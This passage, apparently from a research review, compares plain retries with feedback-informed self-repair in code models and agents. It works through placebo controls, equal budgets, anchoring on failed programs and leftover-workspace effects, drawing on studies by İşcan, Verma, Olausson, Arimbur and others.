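İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran all five arms of the ladder on three open code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Each case paired one model with one problem, and İşcan kept only cases in which none of eight earlier samples had passed the basic tests. Capping the number of cases per model and benchmark left 290.

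In each arm, the model made four attempts per case at a temperature of 0.8. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the basic tests and a second set of tests that did not appear in any prompt. The true feedback listed up to six basic tests that the program had failed. The placebo listed the same number of generic requirements, without function names or values from the task. Every prompt that showed a program also included a statement that the model's solution had failed and a request for a corrected, different one. The notice-only arm, which İşcan ran later, used the same wording without a program.

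| Arm | Cases solved out of 290 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 26 | |
| Notice only | 23 | −3 |
| Failed program | 8 | −15 |
| Failed program and placebo | 11 | +3 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 | +15 |

The total effect is zero, but two of the steps have large effects. Showing the failed program did worse than giving the notice alone, winning 4 discordant cases and losing 19. True feedback did better than the placebo, winning 22 and losing 7 (p = 0.004). The effects of the notice and of the placebo's form were both within the range of chance. On these cases, the content of the feedback offset the harm from showing the program, so the loop reached the same result that plain retries would have reached at lower cost.

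The cause of that damage is less certain because the prompts also differed in length. Those with the notice averaged 478 characters, and those with the failed program averaged 1,290. İşcan did not test an unrelated program, and he names code-like padding of the same length as the missing control. Prompts with true feedback were the longest, at 1,483 characters, so length alone did not prevent success. But useful feedback could have offset any harm from the added length.

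A further arm showed the failed tests without the program and solved only 15 cases, 11 fewer than plain retries. With the program present, the same kind of information had added 15 solved cases. This is evidence against a common objection to test feedback, that a failing test helps mainly as an extra example of what the task requires and so could help a model that had never attempted the task. If that were the main benefit, the tests should have helped without the program too.

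Plain retries and true feedback each solved 20 cases that the other did not, and only 6 cases in common. On cases this hard, two batches of plain retries would also solve largely different cases, so the small overlap does not by itself show that feedback helps with different problems. Measuring how much two plain batches differ would require running a second one.

In an earlier run, İşcan had noticed that showing the model its failed program hurt results. He then fixed his hypotheses before drawing new samples for the same cases. He recorded the plan in his own version-control system, which offers weaker protection than an outside registry. Plain retries again solved 18 more cases than retries with the failed program. On 60 other cases, plain retries led by only one case, and the placebo beat true feedback by 3 discordant cases to 1. Four discordant cases are too few to overturn the main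 result, but they don't support extending it to other problems.

### What makes the arms comparable

The subtraction works only if neighbouring arms differ in nothing but their prompts. They need to start from the same failures, sample at the same temperature, and use the same budget, verdict and stopping rule.

#### The same failures

Arms that start with the same failures have different mixes of failures left after one round. Suppose the model can solve 40 of 100 failures and can never solve the other 60. On the solvable ones, a plain retry succeeds 75% of the time and a retry with feedback 85% of the time. The first round recovers 30 failures in the plain arm and 34 in the feedback arm. In the second round, the plain arm has 10 solvable cases among the remaining 70, so it recovers 10.7%. The feedback arm has only 6 among 66, so it recovers 7.7%. Feedback now appears to hurt, although it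 helps on every solvable case. Experimenters can avoid this error by counting each arm's total recoveries from the shared starting set instead of comparing rates round by round.

Prompts in different arms should also show the same failed attempts. In every round, İşcan used the same failed program in the placebo and true-feedback arms. The arm that showed only a failed program followed its own series of attempts, so its prompts could show different programs after the first round. His +15 for content is therefore a cleaner measurement than his +3 for form.

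#### The same temperature

At temperature zero, a plain retry may reproduce the failed program, as it did in Verma's tests. Any added text can then change the output, so even a placebo would appear to help. A milder version of the same error occurs when the informed arm samples at a higher temperature than the plain arm, because the extra variety can be mistaken for learning.

Using the same temperature for fresh draws and repairs can still favour one of them. In a follow-up paper, *Form, Not Content?* (July 2026), İşcan reports choosing 0.8 for blind sampling because it solved the most cases among the temperatures he tried. The best temperature for fresh draws might not be the best for repairs, so the comparison is worth repeating at more than one temperature.

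#### The same number of attempts or tokens

The July paper also shows how an unequal budget can produce a gain. One experiment tested an allocator, a program that divided each problem's draws among three sampling settings based on how earlier draws had scored. İşcan replayed stored attempts on 80 cases and measured the share of basic tests that the best attempt passed. The allocator beat the best single setting by 6.0 percentage points (p = 0.014).

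But he had stored only eight attempts per setting, so the single setting got 8 draws per case, while the allocator, which could use all three stores, got 12. When both had 8, the allocator's lead shrank to 2.2 points (p = 0.20), and it scored 0.2 points below a random division of 8 draws. Even with 12 draws, it had beaten a random division of the same number by only 0.1 points, so its choices had contributed almost nothing. More draws did help, since doubling the random division's budget from four to eight in the same replay raised its average score from 0.60 to 0.69. İşcan withdrew the original result and left it on record beside the correction.

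Arms with the same number of attempts can still differ in how many tokens they use. In the June study, prompts with true feedback were more than three times as long as plain ones.

The size of the shared budget can also matter. After two of the four attempts in the June study, true feedback had solved 17 cases and plain retries 8, and the two were not level until the fourth attempt. Part of that early lead was probably luck. Plain retries solved 4, 4, 7 and 11 new cases in successive rounds, whereas independent draws should on average solve fewer new cases in each round. At least 13 of the 26 plain-retry successes would have been expected in the first two rounds, which would still have left feedback slightly ahead at a budget of two.

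#### The same verdict and stopping rule

If İşcan had scored his arms on the basic tests alone, plain retries would have beaten feedback by 42 cases to 35. The hidden tests rejected 16 of the 42 and 9 of the 35, leaving the arms tied at 26. Feedback therefore looked either worse than plain retries or equally good, depending on the verdict used. An experiment that applied the lenient verdict to one arm and the strict one to the other could produce a difference in either direction.

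Different stopping rules can also distort the comparison. An arm that stops at its first passing program keeps that program, but an arm that always revises until the last round may replace a correct program with a wrong one. Scoring the first arm on its best program and the second on its final one would make a loss caused by the stopping rule look like an effect of the feedback.

### The two-gate rule

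In the July paper, İşcan turned the placebo comparison into a decision rule called PoPE, for Popperian Placebo-controlled Evaluation. The researcher sets two margins before the experiment. The arm with error content must first beat a baseline by one margin, then beat a placebo of the same form by the other. If it clears only the first margin, the researcher does not credit the gain to the error content, because the form of the prompt could explain it.

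The gates test different things. Where Aphale and Singh's robot instructions beat plain retries, they would still have failed the second gate, because mismatched instructions did just as well. The true feedback in the June study would have failed the first gate, even though it beat the placebo by 15 cases. Failing the first gate is a good reason to prefer plain retries, but it does not mean the model ignored the feedback.

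The PoPE programme covers models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, but its two main experiments used only the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, on 40 hard cases. Each arm had four attempts per case, and a case counted as solved if any attempt passed the basic tests. İşcan never ran the hidden tests because he had reserved them for a second stage that would follow only a positive result.

In the prompting experiment, a controller turned information about errors into repair prompts and updated itself during the run. The baseline was the same controller without updates. One control replaced the error facts with neutral text in the same layout, and another used facts from a different case. In a pilot, the neutral-text control accidentally omitted the task description too, which would have biased the comparison in favor of the real error facts. İşcan corrected this before the main run.

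The second experiment put the error content into an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. He trained the adapter on 1,964 examples from 236 other cases, each linking a task and a failed program to that program's errors. For the placebo adapter, he reassigned the errors so that none stayed with its own task.

| Experiment | Arm | Cases solved out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
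| Prompting | True error content | 10 |
| Prompting | Neutral placebo | 12 |
| Prompting | Errors from another case | 8 |
| Prompting | Controller without updates | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | Adapter trained on true errors | 8 |
| Fine-tuning | Adapter trained on scrambled errors | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | No adapter | 8 |

For prompting, the rule required a lead of 3 cases over the baseline and 5 over each placebo. True content led the baseline by exactly 3, but a difference that large would arise by chance 23% of the time between equally good arms. It finished 2 cases behind the neutral placebo and 2 ahead of the mismatched errors, so it did not meet the second requirement. For fine-tuning, the rule required a lead of 4 cases over both the unmodified model and the scrambled adapter. The adapter with true errors tied with one and trailed the other, so it met neither requirement.

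The fine-tuning result also shows that a falling training loss proves little. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples, fell by more than 99% for both adapters, and the model fitted scrambled errors as closely as true ones. İşcan confirmed that the adapter was active by switching it off, which restored the original model's output exactly. Either memorisation of the examples or the small variety of training tasks would explain both the low loss and the lack of improvement, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

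The baseline in the prompting experiment was a version of the controller. In the fine-tuning experiment, even the unmodified model received its failed program and the true errors on its third and fourth attempts, so neither baseline was a plain retry. The July results therefore test whether a learned store of error information adds anything beyond its form, and they provide little evidence about whether a model should see its failure at all.

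### Why a tie is not equivalence

İşcan repeatedly states that his results do not show true and placebo content to be equally good. Each main comparison rests on only six to eight discordant cases. With six, even a 5 to 1 split in favour of true content gives p = 0.11. He designed the experiments to detect leads of 4 or 5 cases out of 40 (10 to 12.5 percentage points), so they could easily have missed smaller benefits.

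Showing equivalence requires a different test, in which the researcher says in advance how large a difference would matter and then shows that the plausible range of differences lies entirely within that limit. İşcan set no such limit. The true-error adapter and the unmodified model tied because each solved four cases that the other did not. An exact 95% interval for the adapter's share of such discordant cases runs from 16% to 84%. With eight of them, that allows for anything from a deficit of about 5 to a lead of about 5, which includes the lead of 4 he was looking for.

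### What the June study found

Among the 290 cases in the June study, true feedback beat a placebo of nearly the same length by a margin that chance would rarely produce, and İşcan labelled the result "content-attributed" at the time. The July paper credits the June study with defining a "form-not-content wall", which is misleading as a description of its main result.

The label fits some smaller experiments that he later added to the June paper without preregistration. He had noticed that true feedback beat plain retries by 10 on the 109 cases where the best earlier program already passed at least a third of the basic tests, but trailed by 8 on the 159 cases where that program passed none. This would make sense if a nearly correct program is worth repairing and a hopeless one only distracts, but he divided the cases after seeing the results.

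To test the pattern, he drew new attempts for 69 of the nearly solved cases. This time, the failed program with true feedback solved 6 more cases than plain retries (p = 0.073), but only 1 more than the failed program with placebo text. The placebo must therefore have solved 5 more cases than plain retries, whereas among the 290 cases it had solved 15 fewer. Richer feedback, which described what the program had done when it ran, also solved 1 more case than its own placebo.

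The follow-up therefore reproduced neither the benefit of true content nor the harm from showing the program. Both may have different effects on nearly solved cases, or chance may have skewed the results of one experiment. True feedback did not demonstrably beat plain retries in either experiment.

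## Tests of self-repair on short programs

Short programming problems suit controlled comparisons of retries because automated tests can check each program quickly, and an attempt takes so little compute that researchers can draw dozens per problem. They usually study self-repair, an informed retry in which the model receives its failed program, often with an error message, and writes a corrected version.

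### Repair trees and equal budgets

Every repair uses up a call to the model that could have gone to a fresh draw. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, therefore charged both to the same budget. In their procedure, the model first draws several programs from the original prompt. If any of them passes all the tests, the procedure stops. Otherwise the model receives each failed program with its error message, explains the error and writes a corrected program, once or several times per failure. With n initial programs and m repairs of each, this "repair tree" contains up to

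k = n + n × m

programs, and Olausson and colleagues compared its pass rate with the same model's pass@k, checking both against the same complete set of tests.

One test used GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.8 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and competition questions. With 10 initial programs and one repair of each, the pass rate was 1.05 times pass@20. With 2 initial programs and 10 repairs of each, it was 0.97 times pass@22. If pass@20 were 60%, for example, the first result would mean a pass rate of 63%.

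A made-up example shows why the shape of the tree matters. Suppose a fresh draw solves a task 10% of the time. Half of the failed programs are close to correct, and a repair of one of these succeeds 20% of the time. Repairs of the other half never succeed. On average, a repair then succeeds 10% of the time, the same as a fresh draw. Repairing ten different programs once each gives a 65% chance of at least one success, as do ten fresh draws. But repairing one program ten times gives only a 45% chance, because half the time that program can't be repaired.

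In the experiments, adding initial programs improved every model's result relative to the baseline, while adding repairs per program rarely justified the extra computation. Self-repair therefore worked best when it included a lot of independent resampling.

Self-repair gained little even at the best settings. On APPS, GPT-4 beat its baseline by at most 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, and only with many initial programs. On HumanEval, the largest gains were 10% for Code Llama, an open model from Meta, and 3% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% on competition-level APPS problems, but the sample contained only 60 of them. Each of these figures is the maximum over many combinations of n and m, so it is somewhat optimistic. Counting programs leaves out the length of the written explanations, but Olausson and colleagues found the same overall trends when they counted tokens instead.

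### Better explanations of the failure

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at explaining their own bugs. To test this, they had a stronger model write the explanations while the weaker one still wrote the code. Code Llama received explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received them from GPT-4. In every pairing and at all budgets, repair with the stronger model's explanations did better than both repair with the weaker model's own explanations and fresh sampling.

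In a small study, GPT-4 repaired its failed programs using either its own explanations of them or explanations by human programmers. With GPT-4's explanations, 33.3% of repairs passed, compared with 52.6% with the human ones. GPT-4 wrote the repairs in both conditions, so the explanations account for the difference.

These results show that a model can use a good explanation, but not how much of the benefit came from information about the failure. Someone who explains a bug may also reveal the right algorithm, which would have helped on the first attempt too. A suitable control would have the same expert write a hint without seeing the failed program.

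In a related test with robot programs, Aphale and Singh put fixed advice about the task in the prompt from the first attempt. On 700 new scenes, first attempts succeeded 36.9% of the time with the advice and 19.3% without it. Within six attempts, the model with early advice solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% for a model that received feedback chosen after each failure. Chance could explain the difference between those two totals (adjusted p = 0.13). Waiting for a failure before giving advice brought no visible benefit, though the early-advice prompt also changed the instruction for writing the program.

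### Four kinds of retry on MBPP+

Verma's experiment examined what a model's own failed program and its test results contribute to a retry. He used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of code models from Alibaba, on the 378 tasks of MBPP+. Each model first made one greedy attempt at every task. If it failed, it could retry up to eight times at temperature 0.8, stopping at the first success. All four arms started from the same failures:

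- The plain retry repeated the original prompt.
- The second arm added the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.
- The third added the program with a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- The fourth added the same information and asked for a written diagnosis before the new program.

The second arm, which Verma calls a placebo, shows the failed program but contains no imitation of test output, so it is neither a notice-only control nor placebo feedback.

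The table includes the share of first-attempt failures that each arm recovered, calculated from his pass rates.

| Model (first attempts passed) | Retry prompt | Tasks solved | Failures recovered | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (56.6%) | Plain | 74.9% | 42% | 63,000 |
| | Failed program | 68.8% | 28% | 90,000 |
| | Program and test output | 68.8% | 28% | 129,000 |
| | Program, output and diagnosis | 68.8% | 28% | 345,000 |
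| 3B (59.8%) | Plain | 77.8% | 45% | 76,000 |
| | Failed program | 70.9% | 28% | 89,000 |
| | Program and test output | 73.5% | 34% | 84,000 |
| | Program, output and diagnosis | 74.3% | 36% | 284,000 |
| 7B (70.9%) | Plain | 82.0% | 38% | 49,000 |
| | Failed program | 80.2% | 32% | 59,000 |
| | Program and test output | 81.0% | 35% | 55,000 |
| | Program, output and diagnosis | 82.8% | 41% | 122,000 |

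Showing the model its failed program lowered the share of tasks solved by 6.1 percentage points at 1.5B (p = 0.006) and 6.9 at 3B (p < 0.001). These figures include tasks that the model solved on its first attempt. Among tasks that it failed at first, the recovery rate fell by 14 points at 1.5B and 17 at 3B. At 7B the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

Adding the true test output to the failed program changed the total by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points across the three sizes, and none of the changes was statistically significant. At 3B, retries with the test output solved 10 more tasks than retries with the failed program alone, but plain retries solved 16 more than that. İşcan, however, found a clear benefit over placebo text. The two results need not conflict, since his cases were harder and had each already failed eight times.

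The written diagnosis did best at 7B, where it used 2.5 times as many output tokens as plain retries and solved three more tasks, a difference well within chance. Verma's headline claim that plain retries use 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens applies only to the comparison with written diagnosis. Retries with test output but no diagnosis used twice as many tokens as plain retries at 1.5B and about 1.1 times as many at the larger sizes. These figures count only output tokens, but prompts that contain a program also use more input tokens.

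The failing inputs shown to the model in the informed retries came from the same test suite that determined its score, so a model could have passed by handling those inputs as special cases. Despite this possible advantage, the arms that included failing inputs did no better than plain retries.

### How strongly the models stuck to their failed programs

Verma measured anchoring by scoring how much of the code text in consecutive attempts matched in order, from 0 to 1. Pairs that scored above 0.95 counted as near-identical.

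When the prompt included the failed program, the share of near-identical retries rose to 33–68%, and average similarity rose by 0.30 to 0.38 at every model size. *Feedback That Backfires* examines a related behavior at the token level, in small models that repeat failed tool calls.

High similarity is not harmful in itself, because a good repair often changes very little. A five-character correction to a 300-character program leaves more than 95% of the text unchanged. The similarity scores show that the model kept much of its earlier program, but the evidence that this hurt its performance comes only from the pass rates.

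To connect the two, Verma compared the three arms that showed the program. A written diagnosis lowered similarity by 0.04 to 0.12 compared with test output alone. The least anchored arm was the best of the three at 3B and 7B. Verma says this held at every size, but at 1.5B all three arms solved 68.8% of the tasks, so reducing anchoring brought no visible benefit there, even though the diagnosis had lowered similarity by 0.11.

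Aphale and Singh found a much larger difference between editing and starting again. The 85.3% recovery rate of their template feedback came from prompts that left out the failed program. When the prompt included that program and asked the model to edit it, the same kind of feedback led to a recovery rate of 21.4%, far below even plain retries. The edited programs also changed less from one attempt to the next. Either the failed program or the instruction to edit it could have caused the drop, because the experiment added both at once.

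In an earlier round of the same project, the model wrote a critique of its failure, then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. It recovered 56.0%, again less than plain retries, and used more output tokens. Leaving out the failed program therefore does not always make a written lesson worthwhile.

### Is it the model's own program that does harm?

To test whether any block of extra code would distract a small model, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt. He chose them either at random or with a keyword search over the model's own earlier successes. At most 1.7% of the search results closely resembled the correct solution to the task at hand, so the examples rarely gave away the answer.

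| Model | No examples | Random examples | Examples from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 72.8% | 69.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Verma concludes that any effect is smaller than 3.5 points in either direction. He infers that the model's own failed attempt causes the harm, rather than the longer prompt alone.

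The result supports that reading but doesn't settle it. Verma used correct programs as examples and tested them on all tasks, with one attempt per task. The failed programs appeared only on tasks the model had already got wrong, over as many as eight retries. A distraction that does little harm on an average task could do more on hard ones, and the 2.4-point drop at 1.5B is compatible with a real effect. A closer control would show the model an unrelated failed program during the same retries.

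Verma also checked two other explanations. Compressing a model's weights can weaken its ability to use a long prompt, and his main runs used weights of about four bits each. With 16-bit weights, the loss from showing both the program and test output at 1.5 billion parameters was 6.3 points, compared with 6.1 in the main runs, so compression was not the cause. He then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, an open model family from a different developer. The loss from showing the failed program was 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 at 6.7 billion, and adding test output again made no detectable difference.

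### Do weaker models lose more?

Across these six configurations, the loss was smaller for models with better first attempts, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that sticking to a failed program does less harm when the program is closer to correct. He presents the correlation as descriptive because it rests on only six points, two of which come from the same model at different precisions.

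Part of the correlation is also arithmetic. A model that passes 71% of tasks on its first attempt retries only the other 29%, so even a severe effect on those retries can change its overall pass rate only a little. Dividing each loss by the share of tasks that failed corrects for this.

| Model | First attempts passed | Loss in points, all tasks | Loss per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
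| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, 16-bit | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, 4-bit | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

The correlation then falls to about 0.59. The weakest model lost about as many recoveries per failure as the 3B model, although its first attempts succeeded only a third as often. The two largest models still lost the least. So seeing a failure does seem to do less harm in more capable models, but the data don't support a steady relation between that harm and first-attempt ability.

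### Larger and newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports much better results for self-repair. Arimbur tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, five open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba and two Gemini models from Google. After a failure, each model received its program and the error message and could make up to four repairs. All seven improved on their first-attempt scores, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on a cleaned-up version of MBPP with 257 problems.

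Arimbur presents this as an update to the finding by Olausson and colleagues that repair can fail to help weaker models. But Olausson and colleagues compared repair with fresh sampling on the same budget, while Arimbur's headline gains compare five attempts with one. Verma's 1.5B model would also have counted as a success by Arimbur's standard, because it gained 12.2 points with test output, even though it did better with plain retries.

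For four of the models, Arimbur did run five independent samples per problem on HumanEval.

| Model | First attempt | With up to four repairs | Five fresh samples (pass@5) | Repair lead, in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% | +6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 0 |

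Most of the gain from repair disappears when it is compared with fresh samples instead of the first attempt. Repair improved on the first attempt by 4.9 to 14.0 points, but its advantage over fresh samples ranged from −3.1 to +3.6 points. The smallest model again did better when it did not see its failed attempts, while two of the larger models did slightly better when they saw theirs.

The remaining differences are hard to interpret because repairs ran at temperature zero and fresh samples at 0.8, a confound that Arimbur acknowledges. It could favour either method. Greedy decoding may produce a better first program. But if a greedy repair returns the same program with the same error, the next prompt is also the same, and the model may repeat that program until its attempts run out.

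Variation between runs is as large as the gaps between repair and fresh sampling. Arimbur ran Llama 3.3 70B twice with the same basic repair prompt, and after two repairs it had solved 90.9% of the problems in one run and 87.8% in the other. The runs differed by five problems, while repair led fresh sampling by four. Llama 4 Scout's first attempts varied between runs by six problems, which equals repair's lead for that model.

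Arimbur also concludes that repair always used fewer tokens, for example 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the repair loop stopped at its first success, while the pass@5 estimate needed five samples for every problem. A plain retry loop with the same tests could also stop early. If this model's fresh samples passed as often as its greedy first attempts, the loop would need at most 1 + 4 × 0.171, or about 1.7, attempts per problem. At the average number of tokens per sample, that is about 78,000 tokens. By the same estimate, plain retries would use fewer tokens than repair for all four models.

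#### Signs that the error messages helped

Arimbur's MBPP results are better evidence for repair, although he ran no fresh samples there. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 63.8% of the problems on its first attempt and 86.8% after one repair, so the repair recovered about 63% of its failures. Independent retries would recover that many only if nearly all problems were equally hard for the model. If plain retries succeeded half as often as first attempts, as in the BugsInPy experiments, they would have recovered about 32%. Something in the repair prompt probably helped, and the error message is the obvious candidate.

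It is less clear what self-repair helped with, since some failures had little to do with programming. Arimbur's software had to extract the code from each response, and long reasoning text sometimes interfered. When he switched on Qwen3's reasoning mode, its first-attempt score on HumanEval fell from 87.8% to 75.0%, and its repair gain rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but its final score still fell from 92.7% to 89.0%. A system can therefore show a much larger repair gain because it makes more avoidable errors on the first attempt. The same extraction problem lowered the first-attempt score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest repair gain on HumanEval.

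Recovery also varied with the kind of error. On HumanEval, repairs fixed about 77% of failures caused by undefined names, 66% of those caused by invalid syntax, and 45% of those where the program ran but gave a wrong answer. This may be because an undefined name is easy to diagnose from an error message. But a careless slip is also less likely than a misunderstanding of the problem to recur in a new independent attempt, so plain retries might produce the same order. Without the plain-retry rate for each kind of error, it is unclear which errors the feedback helped to fix.

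Asking for more reasoning produced larger gains. With two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points with the basic prompt and 12.2 points when the prompt asked it to work through the error, its cause and the fix. Some of that difference may come from variation between runs. A matching control would ask for the same amount of reasoning in a plain retry.

### Which failures recover

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, followed failed programs through up to ten rounds of refinement. It used GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, MBPP+ and two levels of APPS, in Python and Java. Each model started with five samples per task, so a failure could be compared with other attempts at the same task.

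A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other initial samples had passed. Recovery correlated at 0.71 with whether any initial sample had passed, but at only 0.31 with the share of tests the failed program had passed. The model's general ability to solve the task was therefore a much better predictor of recovery than how close the failed program was to being correct.

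Plain resampling can produce a ratio of this size without any feedback. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.5 on each attempt and can never solve the other half. If at least one of five samples passes, the task is solvable, so a plain retry of any failed sample succeeds 50% of the time. If all five fail, the task is probably impossible, because the model fails only 1 in 32 solvable tasks five times in a row. Just 1 in 33 of the tasks with five failures is solvable, so a plain retry succeeds 1.5% of the time. The first group is therefore 33 times as likely to recover. The ratio stays the same however many retries the model gets, because extra retries help only on solvable tasks.

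The 36-fold difference is therefore not evidence that the models learned from their failures. It does not rule out learning either, since feedback could raise the recovery rate in both groups and leave the ratio unchanged. Retrying the same failed tasks from scratch, without feedback, could help distinguish learning from resampling.

The first round of refinement produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. Similarly, Verma found that 46–53% of the gain came in the first two of eight retries. His plain retries followed the same pattern, so large early gains are compatible with simple resampling.

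Repetition is harder to explain that way. When the model received only a critique, about 38% of the programs that never recovered led to the same wrong program in all ten attempts. When it received the full history of its refinements, about 49% did. These percentages exclude programs that recovered, so they overstate how often models get stuck in general. Some of the repetition may also come from tasks that a model misreads the same way every time, even from a fresh prompt. But the rise from 38% to 49% suggests that a longer record of failures can make a model more likely to repeat itself.

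Providing the full history instead of the critique alone did not improve recovery overall (p > 0.35). On the competition-level APPS problems, the hardest in the study, the recovery rate was 7.5 percentage points lower with the full history.

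## Tests on agents that repair real software

An attempt at a short programming problem produces a single program, while an agent repairing a bug in a real project works in steps. It searches the project's files, edits some of them, and runs tests until it declares the bug fixed or reaches its step limit.

The record of a failed attempt can be very long. In *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a small open model processed an average of 2.4 million tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, because it reread the growing record at every step. Its context, the text it can read at once, held about 65,000 tokens. An informed retry can include only part of such a record, so its result depends on how the experimenter shortens it.

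An agent can run tests partway through an attempt, so it also gets feedback before it fails. Its plain retries therefore include feedback and lack only the information from earlier attempts.

Some attempts end without an edit. The agent may declare the bug fixed without changing a file, or run out of steps while still reading code. Such a failure leaves no faulty edit for a retry to correct or copy.

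### Resetting the workspace

An agent that retries in the same folder finds the edits from its last attempt, even if its prompt is unchanged. A plain retry is an independent draw only if the experimenter first restores the original files, installed software and running processes. Aphale and Singh did the equivalent for their simulated robot by resetting the scene before each retry.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, measured how much leftover work can affect a later attempt. They collected 198 workspaces in which an agent had declared its task complete although hidden tests still failed. Five recent models then received the original request, with no mention of an earlier attempt, in either a clean workspace or one of these. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, GPT-6-Sol solved 65.6% of the tasks from a clean workspace and 33.5% from a leftover one. GLM-5.3-Flash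 had the largest drop, from 68.9% to 15.4%, and the smallest drop was 20.6 points.

Both conditions used the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the drop. The leftover work usually looked nearly finished, and the median DeepSWE workspace already passed 98.4% of the tests. In 59–88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. From a clean workspace, the same models passed 73–88% of those tests. No run discarded the old changes and started over.

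The leftover work came from other models, and the agents weren't warned that it was wrong. An agent might treat its own failed work differently if told that it had failed. But a retry in a workspace that hasn't been cleaned is clearly not an independent sample, even if the agent isn't told about the failure.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

In 2024, many published agents combined a language model with planning, reflection or debugging, and their developers credited these additions for high scores. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple retries could do as well, running each method five times on the 164 short problems of HumanEval.

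The "retry" baseline called GPT-4 up to five times at temperature zero and stopped when a program passed the example tests in the problem description. It relied on the randomness that remains at temperature zero. The "warming" baseline raised the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.5 over the five attempts. Neither baseline passed information from one attempt to the next.

| Method, using GPT-4 | Average accuracy | Average cost of one run |
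|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, which searches a tree of possible solutions | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB, which debugs a program by tracing its execution | 93.3% | $6.36 |

The best of the complex agents matched the warming baseline but cost 2.6 times as much. Reflexion and LATS scored below a single GPT-4 attempt. Results were similar with GPT-4's June 2023 version, where LDB scored 91.2%, warming 90.6% and Reflexion 80.2%.

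These results do not isolate the effect of reflection. Reflexion and LATS generated their own tests, which can reject a correct program, while the simple baselines used the examples supplied with each problem. HumanEval also left little room for improvement, since GPT-4 already solved nine in ten problems. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection and debugging would help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

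### Five kinds of retry on 75 real bugs

Ye and colleagues tested this on 75 of the 501 real bugs in BugsInPy. Each bug had to be reliably reproducible and have a public description, among other requirements. The agent received the description and the output of the tests that exposed the bug. It then had eight responses, and in each it could run a shell command, run the tests or declare the job done.

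With gpt-5.4-mini, 181 first attempts failed. Each failure then got five retries, all from the original workspace:

- The plain retry repeated the original prompt.
- The transcript retry added a shortened record of the failed attempt, including its commands, edits and final test output.
- The lesson retry added notes that the model had written from the same shortened record, covering the suspected cause and the next steps.
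- The digest retry added a list, extracted by software, of the failing tests, the error lines and the files that the attempt had changed.
- The combined retry added both the lesson and the digest.

All four informed prompts also stated that the previous attempt had failed.

| Retry prompt | Failures recovered | Gain over plain retry, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.8% | | |
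| Transcript | 39.2% | +9.4 | −0.5 to +18.9 |
| Lesson | 37.2% | +7.2 | −2.3 to +17.4 |
| Digest | 35.4% | +5.5 | −1.2 to +12.8 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | +9.9 | +1.5 to +19.1 |

All four gains were positive, but none was statistically significant after Ye and colleagues corrected for making four comparisons (the lowest corrected p-value was 0.17). The intervals range from a small loss to a gain of 19 points, which would raise the number of recoveries by more than half.

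#### Lessons and transcripts

The lesson and the transcript came from the same record, so comparing them shows the effect of summarizing it. Retries with the lesson recovered 1.7 points fewer failures than retries with the transcript (interval −8.7 to +4.9). The lesson also needed an extra model call and added $0.009 to the $0.021 cost of a plain retry, while the transcript added $0.004.

In 92.8% of cases, the lessons named a correct file, meaning one that the project's official fix had changed. But among failed attempts that had edited any files, 95% had already edited a correct one, and the lesson named one in 96% of cases. The lessons also listed more than twice as many files as the attempts had edited, so they were less precise. Retries succeeded 37.6% of the time when the lesson put a correct file first and 34.8% of the time when it did not.

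One failure on a bug in the web framework Tornado shows how easily a lesson can get undeserved credit. In the first attempt, the model marked the task as done without changing anything. In its lesson, it identified a reversed check in one function as the cause of the error and recommended correcting it. The next attempt passed, but so did the plain retry and the other three informed retries.

### Fewer retries ended without an edit

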